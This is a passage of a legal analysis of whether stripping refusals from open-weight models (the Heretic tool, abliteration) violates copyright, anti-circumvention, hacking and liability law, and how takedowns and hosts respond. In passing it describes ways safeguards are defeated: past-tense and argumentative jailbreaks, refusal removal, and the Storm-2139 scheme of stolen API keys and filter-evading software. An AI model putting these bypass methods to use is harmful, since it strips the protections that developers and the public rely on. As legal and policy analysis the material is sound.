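The claim fails on the second element because refusals don't control who can open the model file. Anyone can download an open-weight model, copy it and inspect every number in it without running it, and refusals only affect what the model says when it runs. Henderson and Lemley conclude that section 1201(a) is unlikely to apply to openly shared weights, since nobody needs to get around an access control to obtain them.

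Several appeals courts have rejected anti-circumvention claims when people could get to the protected work without bypassing the lock. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), Lexmark's printers had a check that rejected other manufacturers' toner cartridges, and the company argued that this check controlled access to its printer software. The Sixth Circuit disagreed because anyone who bought the printer could read the software straight from its memory. The court said that Section 1201(a) does not naturally cover a measure that "restricts one form of access but leaves another route wide open". The Fifth Circuit reasoned the same way about a USB dongle that supposedly guarded a drilling database, where the defendant had opened the database with ordinary open-source software.

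Some models, such as Llama, do have a gate in front of the download. Dana went through it in the ordinary way, and removing refusals afterwards does not change how she got access. Even if she had given a false name, she probably would not have circumvented the gate. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a company entered a rival's website using a password issued to somebody else. A New York court held that the company had bypassed the permission needed to use the password, but not the password protection itself. Marek never went through the gate because he got a redistributed copy, and Meta's licence allows that redistribution.

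*MDY v. Blizzard*, a case about *World of Warcraft* bots, gives developers a possible argument. According to a survey of recent cases by the legal directory Chambers (2026), the Ninth Circuit treated parts of the game differently. Blizzard's anti-cheat software did not control access to the code, graphics and sounds, because players could reach those on their own computers, but it did control access to elements of the game on Blizzard's server. A developer might argue that a harmful answer is similar to those server elements, because it exists only while the model is running and the refusal blocks it.

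The comparison is weak. Every player had to connect to Blizzard's server, whereas an open-weight model runs on the user's machine without connecting to the developer's servers. A refusal also doesn't block access to an existing work, because the model hasn't generated the answer yet. Under the Copyright Office's rule on human authorship, that answer would probably have no copyright anyway.

### Robots.txt and the YouTube cases

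Recent lawsuits over AI training data have forced courts to decide what counts as an access control, although the AI companies are usually the defendants in these cases. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a publisher complained that OpenAI's web crawler had ignored its robots.txt files, which list pages that crawlers are asked not to visit. A New York federal court dismissed the section 1201 claim in December 2025. In a passage quoted by Barry Sookman, a Canadian copyright lawyer, the judge compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, since a crawler can reach the page simply by disregarding the request. The court found that robots.txt does not control access and that ignoring it is not circumvention.

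Ziff Davis then proposed a fuller complaint, which alleged that reputable crawlers follow robots.txt by default and that OpenAI had reconfigured its crawlers to ignore it. The judge refused to allow the amendment three days after the first ruling. A robots.txt file had no effect on a crawler unless the crawler's maker chose to follow it.

A developer could fairly distinguish refusals from robots.txt, because a refusal works on everyone who uses the unmodified model, whether or not they choose to respect it, and removing it takes some technical effort. But this distinction does not answer the objection in *Lexmark*, because even an effective refusal does not block the user's access to the weights.

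Claimants who say that a technical lock protected the content have done better in the YouTube cases. By May 2026, according to Chambers, claimants had filed more than twenty lawsuits over automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data. Many concern YouTube's "rolling cipher", which scrambles the address of the video file with a method that changes periodically. In the record companies' case against Udio, Judge Hellerstein (2026) recorded the companies' allegation that the cipher controls access to content and hinders outside services. Several courts have found such allegations sufficient for a claim to proceed.

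Suno argued that the cipher could not control access to music that YouTube streams free to anyone. In August 2026 Saylor rejected this as a reason to block the claim at the outset. He relied on cases about DVDs, in which film studios gave decryption keys only to licensed makers of players. On Suno's reasoning, he said, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a player with every disc. The test is whether people ordinarily have to go through an authorised process to reach the work. He did not decide how the cipher and the downloading software work, so the record companies still have to prove their claim.

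This helps a developer only slightly, because it means that giving a model away does not automatically rule out an access control. But YouTube allegedly scrambles the address of its files, whereas developers of open-weight models publish theirs unscrambled.

Two open questions could matter later. In *Yout v. RIAA* (2022), a Connecticut court took a broad view of access controls and found that software for saving YouTube audio circumvented one, partly because the software altered a value in the web request. Yout's appeal was still pending in May 2026. Chambers also asks whether a general security measure counts if nobody put it there to protect copyright. A court that said no would have another reason not to count refusals, which developers introduce mainly to prevent harm.

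### The theory that refusals guard memorised text

The developer's most ingenious argument is based on the books, articles and lyrics that a model may have memorised in training, rather than on the weights themselves. Many of those works are certainly under copyright. Developers train models not to recite them, and ChatGPT will decline a request to read out *Harry Potter*. If the refusal counts as a lock on the memorised text, then someone who removes it has circumvented the protection on a copyrighted work.

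Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer will try this, and think it even less likely to succeed. They point out that the supposed lock is easy to bypass. Users have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense or by arguing with the model, and companies have accidentally weakened refusals while customising a model with the developer's own tools. Refusals also limit what the model will write without preventing access to what is inside it, so someone who copies the weights also copies any memorised text.

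Some open-weight releases provide another reply. Meta published Llama 4 Scout both with and without the training that turns it into a chat assistant. If the model memorised a novel, it probably did so in the early training that both versions share. A person who wants the novel can therefore use the version that Meta never taught to refuse, which is like the unlocked front door in *Lexmark*. The reply does not work for models such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI released only after training it to be a chat assistant.

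Another problem with the theory is that liability under section 1201 depends on whether the copyright owner authorised access, and the owner of a memorised novel is its author or publisher, not the AI developer. A publisher might claim that a modifier had bypassed a measure protecting its book, but it would first have to explain how a refusal that the developer added without consulting it operates with its authority. A developer that relied on memorised text would also concede a point to the authors who are suing AI companies.

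Treating a model's refusal as a copy control avoids some of these problems, since a model that won't recite a song in a sense restricts copying. But the law bans only tools for getting around copy controls, not the act of doing so, so someone who privately modifies a model would not violate it. A toolmaker could argue that a program like Heretic is mainly meant to make models answer requests in general, and that reciting novels is at most a side effect.

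### The Copyright Office's view

Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from the ban on circumventing access controls. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one that would let them test whether AI systems are trustworthy, for instance by checking for bias or harmful output. Their evidence was about closed services that companies run on their own servers.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights* (2024) advised against the exemption, chiefly because most of the research did not appear to break section 1201 in the first place. The Register, who heads the Office, went through the obstacles that researchers had described:

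- **Accounts.** A login system is a classic access control, and hacking one could violate the section. Opening a new account after a ban does not, because the researcher is still using valid credentials.
- **Rate limits.** These restrict how often a user can send requests. They require the user to hold back and do not require any information or process to gain access.
- **Guardrails.** The Register included filters on what goes in and out, hidden instructions to the model, and safety training. None of them effectively controls access, because an almost endless variety of prompts will get through and produce an answer.

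She added that jailbreak prompts probably do not count as circumvention either, because the system handles them like any other prompt. The user's main risk is that the company will enforce its terms of service.

Her remarks on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples, come closest to addressing refusal removal. She wrote that a section 1201 claim over fine-tuning would face "several challenges". She considered safety training unlikely to be an effective control, both for the reason she gave about guardrails generally and because research had shown that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken it. She also noted that nobody had conclusively determined whether copyright covers AI models.

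The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted her advice in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that Suzy Wilson, a senior lawyer at the Office, said the decision was not a comment on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

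The Office's view does not bind courts, and the Register did not consider people who edit weights on their own machines. But her reasoning about safety training applies at least as strongly to them, since they already have the whole file.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed in part. It thought that a prompt could violate the section if it extracted hidden instructions that a model was trained not to reveal. The argument is stronger for those instructions than for a harmful answer, because they are existing text that the user is not supposed to see. It has little to do with open weights, because the download does not include the company's hidden instructions.

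The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose allies had asked for the exemption, welcomed the Register's reading but regretted that researchers still had no formal protection. It warned that breaking encryption for research outside computer security probably remains illegal.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), dated 28 October 2026, groups the new exemption requests into ten classes and sets 7 December as the deadline for the first comments. Renewed exemptions will last until October 2030. The Office denied the AI request in 2024, so there is no exemption to renew, and the deadline for proposing new ones passed in August. Even a broad exemption would not protect toolmakers, because only Congress can add exceptions to the bans on tools.

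### European and British rules on digital locks

EU law is broader than section 1201 in one respect, because Article 6 of the 2001 Copyright Directive forbids people to get around copy controls as well as access controls, if they know or should know what they are doing. Computer programs come under a narrower rule in the 2009 Software Directive, which covers people who circulate tools whose sole intended purpose is to defeat a program's protection, or who keep such tools for commercial purposes. The UK has kept the same division in its copyright statute.

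A court would therefore have to decide whether weights are a computer program. If they are, someone who removes refusals at home falls outside the rule, and a toolmaker can argue the tool has other purposes. If they are some other kind of work, the ban on circumvention itself also applies. In both cases, the lock has to prevent something copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or adapting the work. Refusals do not prevent anyone from copying or adapting the weights, so the claim would probably fail in Europe for much the same reason as in the United States.

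### Hacking law and one's own computer

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It also covers intentional damage to a computer. Victims can sue as well, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

Companies used to bring CFAA claims against people who merely broke a website's rules. The Supreme Court largely ended that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person does that only by entering a part of the system that is off limits to them.

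A person who removes refusals from a downloaded model is working on their own computer and needs no one else's authorization to use it. The developer's servers were involved only during the download, which the developer invited. The developer may consider the edited model damaged, but the owner of the machine authorized the change.

Some scholars have nonetheless argued that the CFAA could sometimes apply to people who bypass a model's safeguards. They reason that a model trained to refuse help with cyberattacks has a closed-off part, and that someone who removes the refusals gains unauthorised access to it. The Act's definition of exceeding authorised access offers some support, since it covers altering information that a person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter", and Meta's licence forbids removing the refusals.

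Henderson and Lemley call it a stretch to describe removing a model's safety training as hacking, because the developer has already handed over the entire model. Researchers can even inspect the model to find which weights are responsible for refusals. *Van Buren* also makes it hard to argue that breaching a licence is hacking, since the Court worried about turning every breach of terms into a crime. Removing the refusals does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), though a user who then breaks into somebody else's system with the modified model's help may well violate it.

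An older claim, trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property), fails for a similar reason. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent Intel staff thousands of emails criticizing the company. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had not harmed its computers. Someone who edits a model file at home does not touch the developer's computers.

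### The Computer Misuse Act and its offence of supplying tools

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to get unauthorised access to a program or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer. Unlike the CFAA, the Act does not create a right to sue, so a developer would have to persuade the authorities to prosecute or bring a private prosecution.

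British law treats access as unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access to the program or data and has no consent from someone who is. Because this wording covers data as well as machines, it gives a British prosecutor a slightly stronger basis for a case than an American one would have. But a developer that offers its weights to the public has consented to people opening them. Meta could argue that it never consented to edits that remove safety training. A modifier could reply that the licence allows modification and that breaching one of its conditions is a matter for the civil courts. A prosecution on those facts looks very unlikely.

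Section 3A is a greater threat to some modifiers and toolmakers. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an "article", which can be a program or data, intending it to be used for one of the Act's main offences, or who supplies one believing it is likely to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years. The CFAA has no general offence for hacking tools, though it covers trafficking in stolen passwords. EU countries have comparable offences under a 2013 directive, which requires intent.

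Removing safety training from a lawful copy of a model is not an offence under the Act, so a tool used for this does not help anyone commit one. The modified model might still help someone commit an offence. If someone strips the refusals from a coding model and offers it on a cybercrime forum for breaking into company networks, the model is plausibly an article they intend others to use for unauthorised access. A prosecutor would not have to prove anything about copyright or licences.

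The case against someone who uploads a general-purpose model to Hugging Face is far weaker. The uploader may know that a few downloaders will misuse it, but the prosecution has to show that the uploader believed misuse was likely. Under official guidance, prosecutors in England and Wales should also consider whether an article is in wide legitimate use and whether its maker designed it for crime. Security testers use these models, which would help the uploader's defence.

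### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has used hacking law against people who evaded the safeguards on an AI service. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified defendants in federal court in Virginia. It said that three of them ran a scheme to sell access to its Azure OpenAI Service, which included the image generator DALL-E, and that the other seven were the scheme's customers. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139.

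According to Microsoft, the group used stolen API keys that belonged to paying customers. An API key is a code that identifies a customer's software to the service and lets Microsoft bill for its use. The group connected the keys to software called de3u, which let people generate images without writing code and was designed to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting prompts that triggered its content filters. The group resold this access with instructions for making prohibited material, including sexual images of celebrities. Its service ran from about July to September 2024, when Microsoft shut it down.

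Microsoft brought claims under the CFAA, the DMCA, US trademark law and the federal racketeering statute, and for trespass to chattels and interference with contracts. It also alleged wire fraud and fraud with access devices, which include stolen account codes. The table compares what each main claim requires with the position of someone who edits downloaded weights.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Someone editing downloaded weights |
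|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Unauthorised access to a computer | Uses their own computer |
| DMCA, section 1201 | Circumvention of an access control on a copyrighted work | Meets no lock on the file |
| Trademark | Use of a name or mark in a way likely to confuse | Liable only if people think the developer made or approved the model |
| Racketeering | A pattern of listed crimes, such as wire fraud | Commits none by editing |
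| Trespass to chattels | Harmful interference with the claimant's property | Does not touch the developer's servers |
| Interference with contracts | Deliberate disruption of a contract with someone else | Takes no customer's key and runs up no bill |

The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, whose names it withheld because of possible criminal investigations, and was preparing to refer the matter to police in several countries. Courts grant such orders early in a case to stop ongoing harm, so the orders did not settle whether every claim was sound.

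The DMCA claim may have been one of Microsoft's weaker claims. In 2024 the Register of Copyrights noted that most trial courts do not treat the unauthorised use of valid credentials as circumvention, and a stolen API key is a valid credential. Microsoft could instead cite the software's attempts to get around its filters, but the Register had also said that filters do not control access. The CFAA claim avoided both problems because outsiders had used stolen keys to get into Microsoft's computers.

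Because the group used stolen keys, Microsoft could also see which customers' accounts were producing prohibited images, cancel the keys and trace some of the traffic. If the group had instead downloaded an open image model and removed its safeguards, it would have needed no stolen keys, and Microsoft would have had no logs to examine. The group could have sold the same pictures without giving the model's developer a claim under the CFAA. Abliteration.ai also sells access to a model without refusals, but its position differs from Storm-2139's if it obtained its copy of GLM-5.3 lawfully and runs it on machines it owns or rents.

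### If a developer locked the weights

A developer could make these laws more likely to apply by encrypting its model. If Meta released an encrypted model that ran only inside a Meta program that held the key, someone who wanted to remove the model's refusals would first have to decrypt the weights. Section 1201 explicitly includes decryption in its definition of circumvention.

Owning a lawful copy would not be a defence. In *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), VidAngel bought DVDs and decrypted them with unlicensed software. The Ninth Circuit held that the right to watch the discs on an authorised player did not give the company the right to decrypt them another way. Anyone who distributed a program to unlock Meta's file would risk a claim under the ban on circumvention tools.

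Section 1201 protects encryption only if it controls access to a copyrighted work, so encrypting the weights alone would not help Meta if copyright does not cover them. Meta could encrypt some of its ordinary software in the same package, so that anyone who decrypted the package also gained access to copyrighted code. How much this would help depends on the court. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage-door openers, the Federal Circuit required a connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY*.

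The CFAA would still hardly apply to someone who decrypted a file on their own computer. It could apply if the program had to fetch its key from Meta's server and someone used stolen credentials to get it, which would resemble Storm-2139. The British Act might go further, because its test for unauthorised access depends on who is entitled to control access to the data. A prosecutor could argue that Meta never consented to anyone opening the encrypted file, even on the modifier's own machine.

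The lock would make the model less attractive commercially, since people choose open-weight models largely because they can edit them and run them in software of their choice. They could do neither with an encrypted model unless Meta's program allowed it. The lock would also protect the weights only until someone posted a decrypted copy. People who downloaded that copy would not have broken any lock, so if they removed the refusals, Meta would again have to rely on copyright and its licence.

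## Takedown notices and the sites that host modified models

A developer that wants a modified model off the internet can ask the site that stores the file to remove it without first filing a lawsuit. US copyright law gives the site a strong reason to agree. Meta tried this in 2023 with leaked Llama weights. In May 2026, a company acting for Meta sent a legal notice directly to the Heretic project.

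### How a notice removes a file

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, part of the DMCA, protects online services from having to pay damages when their users infringe copyright. This protection is called a safe harbour, and it has conditions. A host does not have to monitor what people upload, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* explains, but it must act "expeditiously" once a copyright owner sends a proper notice. It must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The US Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the procedure:

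1. **Notice.** The copyright owner or its agent identifies the work and the offending file, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use.
2. **Removal.** The host takes the file down and promptly tells the person who uploaded it.
3. **Counter-notice.** The uploader can reply that the removal was a mistake.
4. **Lawsuit or restoration.** The host puts the file back 10 to 14 business days after the counter-notice, unless the owner reports that it has sued the uploader.

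A judge is involved only at the last step. If Meta complained about the Llama model that Marek posted, Hugging Face would not have to decide whether anyone can own model weights. It could lose the safe harbour if it kept the file, and it would lose little by deleting it. Meta also would not need to register a copyright before sending the notice.

To object, Marek would have to give his name, address and telephone number, agree to be sued in a US federal court, and state under penalty of perjury that he believed the removal was a mistake. Many modifiers use pseudonyms and might rather lose the file than identify themselves. If Marek didn't object, Meta could still ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the host to identify him, although the host might know only his email address.

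The penalty for a false notice is unlikely to deter Meta. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that something infringes must pay the resulting damages and legal fees. But in *Lenz v. Universal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a sender who honestly believes the material infringes is not liable, even if the belief is wrong. The cases protecting object code give Meta some basis to believe it owns its weights. The sender's declaration under penalty of perjury covers only its authority to act for the owner.

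Doubts about copyright in weights matter again if Marek sends a counter-notice. Meta then has about two weeks to sue, and because Llama is a US work, Meta must first apply to register the copyright. The Copyright Office offers a faster service for applicants facing litigation, but it would still ask whether a human wrote the weights. Meta could sue even if the Office refused registration, though the refusal would probably weaken its case.

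Dana, who accepted Meta's licence, could object on different grounds. The Copyright Office gives a valid licence as an example of a reason to send a counter-notice, and she could say that Meta's permission to share modified models still applied when she uploaded hers. Meta would therefore be wise to terminate her licence before complaining to the host.

A notice is much less suited to a model released under Apache 2.0 or MIT, because those licences let anyone post a modified version. It is also poorly suited to software that removes safety training but contains none of the developer's weights. A developer could instead accuse the toolmaker of distributing a circumvention tool, as the record industry did in October 2020 over youtube-dl, a program that downloads online videos. GitHub removed youtube-dl, then restored it the following month after lawyers for its maintainers argued that it broke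 no digital lock. GitHub also promised to have experts review such complaints. A complaint about Heretic would be weaker still, because a model's refusals do not control access to its weights.

### Meta's notices over the leaked Llama weights

Meta announced the first version of Llama in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within weeks, someone had leaked them through a file-sharing network. These early models had not received the safety training that later chat versions did, so the dispute was about unauthorised distribution rather than the removal of refusals. But Meta claimed that it owned the weights, which is the same claim it would need to make against a modified model.

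One target was a GitHub project called llama-dl, which offered a script for downloading the leaked files. In a notice dated 20 March and sent through the contractor OpSec Online, Meta (2023) identified its work only by name and a link to the blog post announcing it, and did not explain why copyright would cover weights. The contractor also said it had looked at a representative number of "forks", copies of the project that other users keep under their own accounts, and believed that all or most of them infringed too. Based on that statement, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

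GitHub did not endorse the claim by doing so. It says that it makes no judgment about the merit of the notices it receives and posts in its public archive.

The owner of llama-dl then sent a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report, GitHub restored the project and Meta appeared to take no further legal action. Meta had removed hundreds of repositories with one email, but it would have had to go to court to keep the main one offline.

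Hugging Face also received a request from Meta and handled it more openly. In a post on the site titled *Legal issue(s)*, the user osanseviero announced that Meta had asked for the removal of a page that Meta said distributed Llama without permission. Hugging Face was investigating, and osanseviero invited both Meta and the page's owner to respond, in public if possible.

Henderson and Lemley write that Meta "eventually gave up" as the model spread and recipients began contesting its requests. They cite only the GitHub notice for this, which cannot show why Meta stopped. Meta may have lost interest in the leak because in July 2023 it released Llama 2 under a licence that let the public download and share the weights.

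### Meta's notice to Heretic

The 2026 notice concerned models whose refusals had been removed. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which summarizes a statement posted on Reddit, a services provider representing Meta contacted the Heretic project electronically. Heretic then removed all Llama derivatives from the model repositories it controlled. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* gives much the same account.

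The project's statement that it was "recanting" was almost certainly a joke about the name Heretic, though Techyon reports it as a sincere change of position. In the same statement, the project promised AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity", and in a separate post on GitHub it quoted Giordano Bruno, whom the Inquisition burned for heresy in 1600. The project complied, but it does not seem to have accepted that Meta was right.

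The legal basis for the notice is unclear, because neither Techyon nor AI-Radar reproduces the notice or names the law Meta relied on. A section 512 notice would normally go to the host, but this one went to the people who had posted the models. It may have been an ordinary demand letter alleging copyright infringement, breach of the Llama licence, or both. The licence also forbids helping others to remove safeguards, so Meta could have complained about the software too. However, the reported removals covered only Llama models, and the software stayed online.

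It is also unclear whether Meta wrote to anyone else. Thousands of other people have used Heretic, and the project could not delete models from their accounts, so its compliance is weak evidence of how many modified Llama models were removed.

At about the same time, or earlier, the project began to worry about depending on American companies. It copied its source code to Codeberg, a non-profit host in Germany, and said more copies would follow elsewhere.

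### What a host risks by refusing

According to the Copyright Office, a US host doesn't have to comply with a takedown notice, and one that refuses loses only the safe harbour. How much that loss matters depends on whether the host would otherwise be liable, which a recent Supreme Court decision has made much less likely.

The US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* concerned an internet provider whose customers shared music illegally. Over about two years, Cox received 163,148 notices linking its subscribers to infringement, and it cut off only 32 subscribers for that reason. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Court threw out that result, holding that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough.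 The copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use.

Unlike Cox, Hugging Face stores the disputed files and can delete them individually. Still, modified models are a tiny share of what it hosts, so it clearly has substantial lawful uses. A small site that advertised itself as the place to get Llama models Meta had banned would be at greater legal risk, because the advertising could show that it encouraged infringement.

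*Cox* also helps toolmakers. Heretic has a substantial lawful use because it works on models whose licences allow refusal removal. A toolmaker who promoted a program specifically as a way to infringe Meta's copyright would lose much of this protection.

The ruling did not change another form of liability. A host can still be liable if it profits directly from infringement and fails to use its power to stop it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Hugging Face has that power, but a developer would struggle to show that the site profits directly from files people download for free.

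Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but warned that internet providers now had little reason to follow the DMCA's rules. Hosts may be more cautious than internet providers. GitHub joined its owner Microsoft and others in asking the Court for a narrower standard of liability, but it still describes section 512 as especially critical to its business. Complying with a takedown notice costs less than defending a lawsuit, even one the host expects to win, and Hugging Face also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it distributes.

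Section 230 of the Communications Act, enacted in 1996, governs claims unrelated to copyright. It bars courts from treating a host as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a fraud victim sued Hugging Face merely for making a modified model available, the company would probably get the case dismissed early. Section 230 also protects a host that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable, so a modifier whose model the host removes is unlikely to win a lawsuit to restore it.

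Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and some sex-trafficking claims, among others. A separate federal law requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. Section 230 also does not cover material that the host helped to create, so if a site runs a model on its own servers, a claimant could argue that the site's system produced the harmful answer. Abliteration.ai would find it especially hard to blame someone else, because it removed the refusals itself and generates the answers its customers pay for.

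### Notices under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosts, including American ones, that serve users in the EU. Anyone, not only a copyright owner, can notify a host of illegal content. The host must decide on the notice carefully, and it must normally give the uploader its reasons if it removes something. A host that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability.

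A notice gives the host this knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. This could be a serious problem for Meta, because deciding whether European copyright protects model weights requires such an examination. An American host can ignore doubt about whether the weights are protected, but the same doubt gives a European host a reason to leave the file up. A host could act much more easily on a notice about a model advertised for making sexual images of children.

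The Act also requires hosts to enforce their own terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. Someone in Europe who modifies models may therefore have grounds to complain if a host deletes one model and leaves nearly identical ones online.

### What Hugging Face and GitHub allow

Hugging Face has no general ban on models without refusals. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But someone who removes a model's refusals can argue that this makes the model more willing to answer everything, and that nobody designed it for hacking in particular.

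That reply is harder to make when the label mentions hacking. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. The same account's other abliterated GLM-5.3 model stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another account's version also stayed up. Its makers described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said they had tested it by producing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only the first model.

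Uploaders can easily avoid a rule that depends on labels by giving the same weights a blander name. Testing every model would be slow and would not settle which ones to remove, because a model that writes attack code for a criminal will also write it for a security tester. Stokel-Walker adds that NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face has made the question more pressing. NVIDIA's main model licence no longer bans bypassing guardrails.

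GitHub allows code with research or educational value, and Heretic can fit within that policy. GitHub would probably have to change the policy, or find that Heretic directly supported unlawful attacks, before removing it on safety grounds.

### What removal achieves

Taking a model off Hugging Face makes it harder to find, because people search the site by name and tag, and many programs for running models at home download directly from it. In May, the Heretic project acknowledged that its models were mainly available through Hugging Face, with only a few copies on ModelScope, a Chinese site. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but this was different from offering the results to everyone. A few accounts are responsible for most downloads of modified models, so a host could cause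 real inconvenience by closing some of those accounts for repeat infringement.

The inconvenience caused by a takedown might not last long, because anyone who has already downloaded the model can upload it elsewhere, and anyone with the original weights can make a new modified version. The tool Heretic needs only two lines of instructions, according to WYSU, so deleting modified models achieves much less while the tool remains available.

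The tool is also much easier to preserve. Each release of Heretic takes up 200 to 300 kilobytes, while a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The project has put its releases on IPFS, a peer-to-peer network where anyone with a copy of a file can share it. No single company can delete a file from the whole network, but the file stays available only while somebody stores it.

Other backups are less secure than they look. Heretic has many forks on GitHub, but GitHub could disable them all at once, as it did with the whole llama-dl network in 2023 in response to a single notice. Ronacher (2026) reports in *Codeberg Divides* that Codeberg recently excluded projects written largely with generative AI, which could affect Heretic if AI wrote much of its code.

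A preserved copy also needs someone to maintain it. The Codeberg version was read-only in May, so people could download the code but not collaborate on it there. Only Weidmann could approve changes to the official project, and the Free Press Journal has since reported that he died in late November. Existing releases should keep working on the models they were built for, but someone else will have to adapt the program to new models with different designs.

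## Product liability and negligence when a modified model causes harm

Someone hurt by a user of a modified model has to sue to get compensation, since taking the model offline provides none. The injured person can do this without owning a copyright or having a contract with anyone. The main options are negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, and product liability, which in its strict form does not. The end user who did the harm is almost always liable but may be in prison or have no money. The injured person will therefore seek compensation from the modifier, and then from the original developer.

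### What an American product claim requires

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many states follow section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often use as a guide. It requires five things:

1. **A product.** A product must have caused the harm, as opposed to a service or an idea.
2. **A commercial seller.** The defendant must be in the business of selling such products.
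3. **A defect.** The product must have been unreasonably dangerous when it left the defendant.
4. **No substantial change.** It must have reached the user in much the same condition.
5. **Causation.** The defect must have physically harmed a person or property.

The claimant does not have to be the buyer. In *West v. Caterpillar* (1976), the Florida Supreme Court let foreseeable bystanders sue, as courts in other states had already done.

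### Whether a model is a product

The Restatement's examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products, even when they are sold in a physical product such as a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that they had no product liability claim over the book's contents.

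The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbots on the Character A.I. app, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway distinguished the app's design from the ideas it expressed, and held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from design defects. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its chatbots human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway drew on a Florida trial court's ruling against Lyft, which treated the company's app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone.

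Her ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the app was defective. In July 2025 she refused to certify an early appeal, as the National Law Review notes, and the parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the case as confirmation that courts are extending design-based product claims to AI. But the law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give claimants "false hope".

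Later cases have not settled the matter. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court would not extend product liability to social media. California has grouped several lawsuits against OpenAI in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the order grouping them concerned only how to manage them. In a father's lawsuit over his son's suicide, Google argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In all the chatbot cases, the defendant ran the model on its own servers.

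In one respect, a downloaded model resembles a water heater more than ChatGPT does, because it is a finished file that does not change after delivery. But if a modified model explains how to make a weapon, a complaint about that explanation starts to resemble the one about the mushroom book. The claimant would have a stronger argument against the decision to remove the refusals, an engineering choice that affects every request. Judge Conway accepted a similar argument when she reasoned that the boy's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The modifier could reply that refusals, unlike age checks, exist only to control content, so a claim about missing refusals is a claim about what the model says.

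### Whether the modifier is a commercial seller

Strict liability does not apply to occasional sellers. The Restatement's example is someone who once sells a jar of jam to a neighbour. A hobbyist who uploads a modified model and earns nothing from it is even less like a commercial seller.

A company can face strict liability for a product it gives away, since courts have applied it to free samples and other goods that businesses supply without selling them. In *Samuel Friedland v. Amoroso* (1994), Florida extended it to companies that lease products. Meta gives Llama away, but as part of its business. People who post free models and also take donations or sell early access fall between Meta and the hobbyist, and a court would have to decide when that activity becomes a business.

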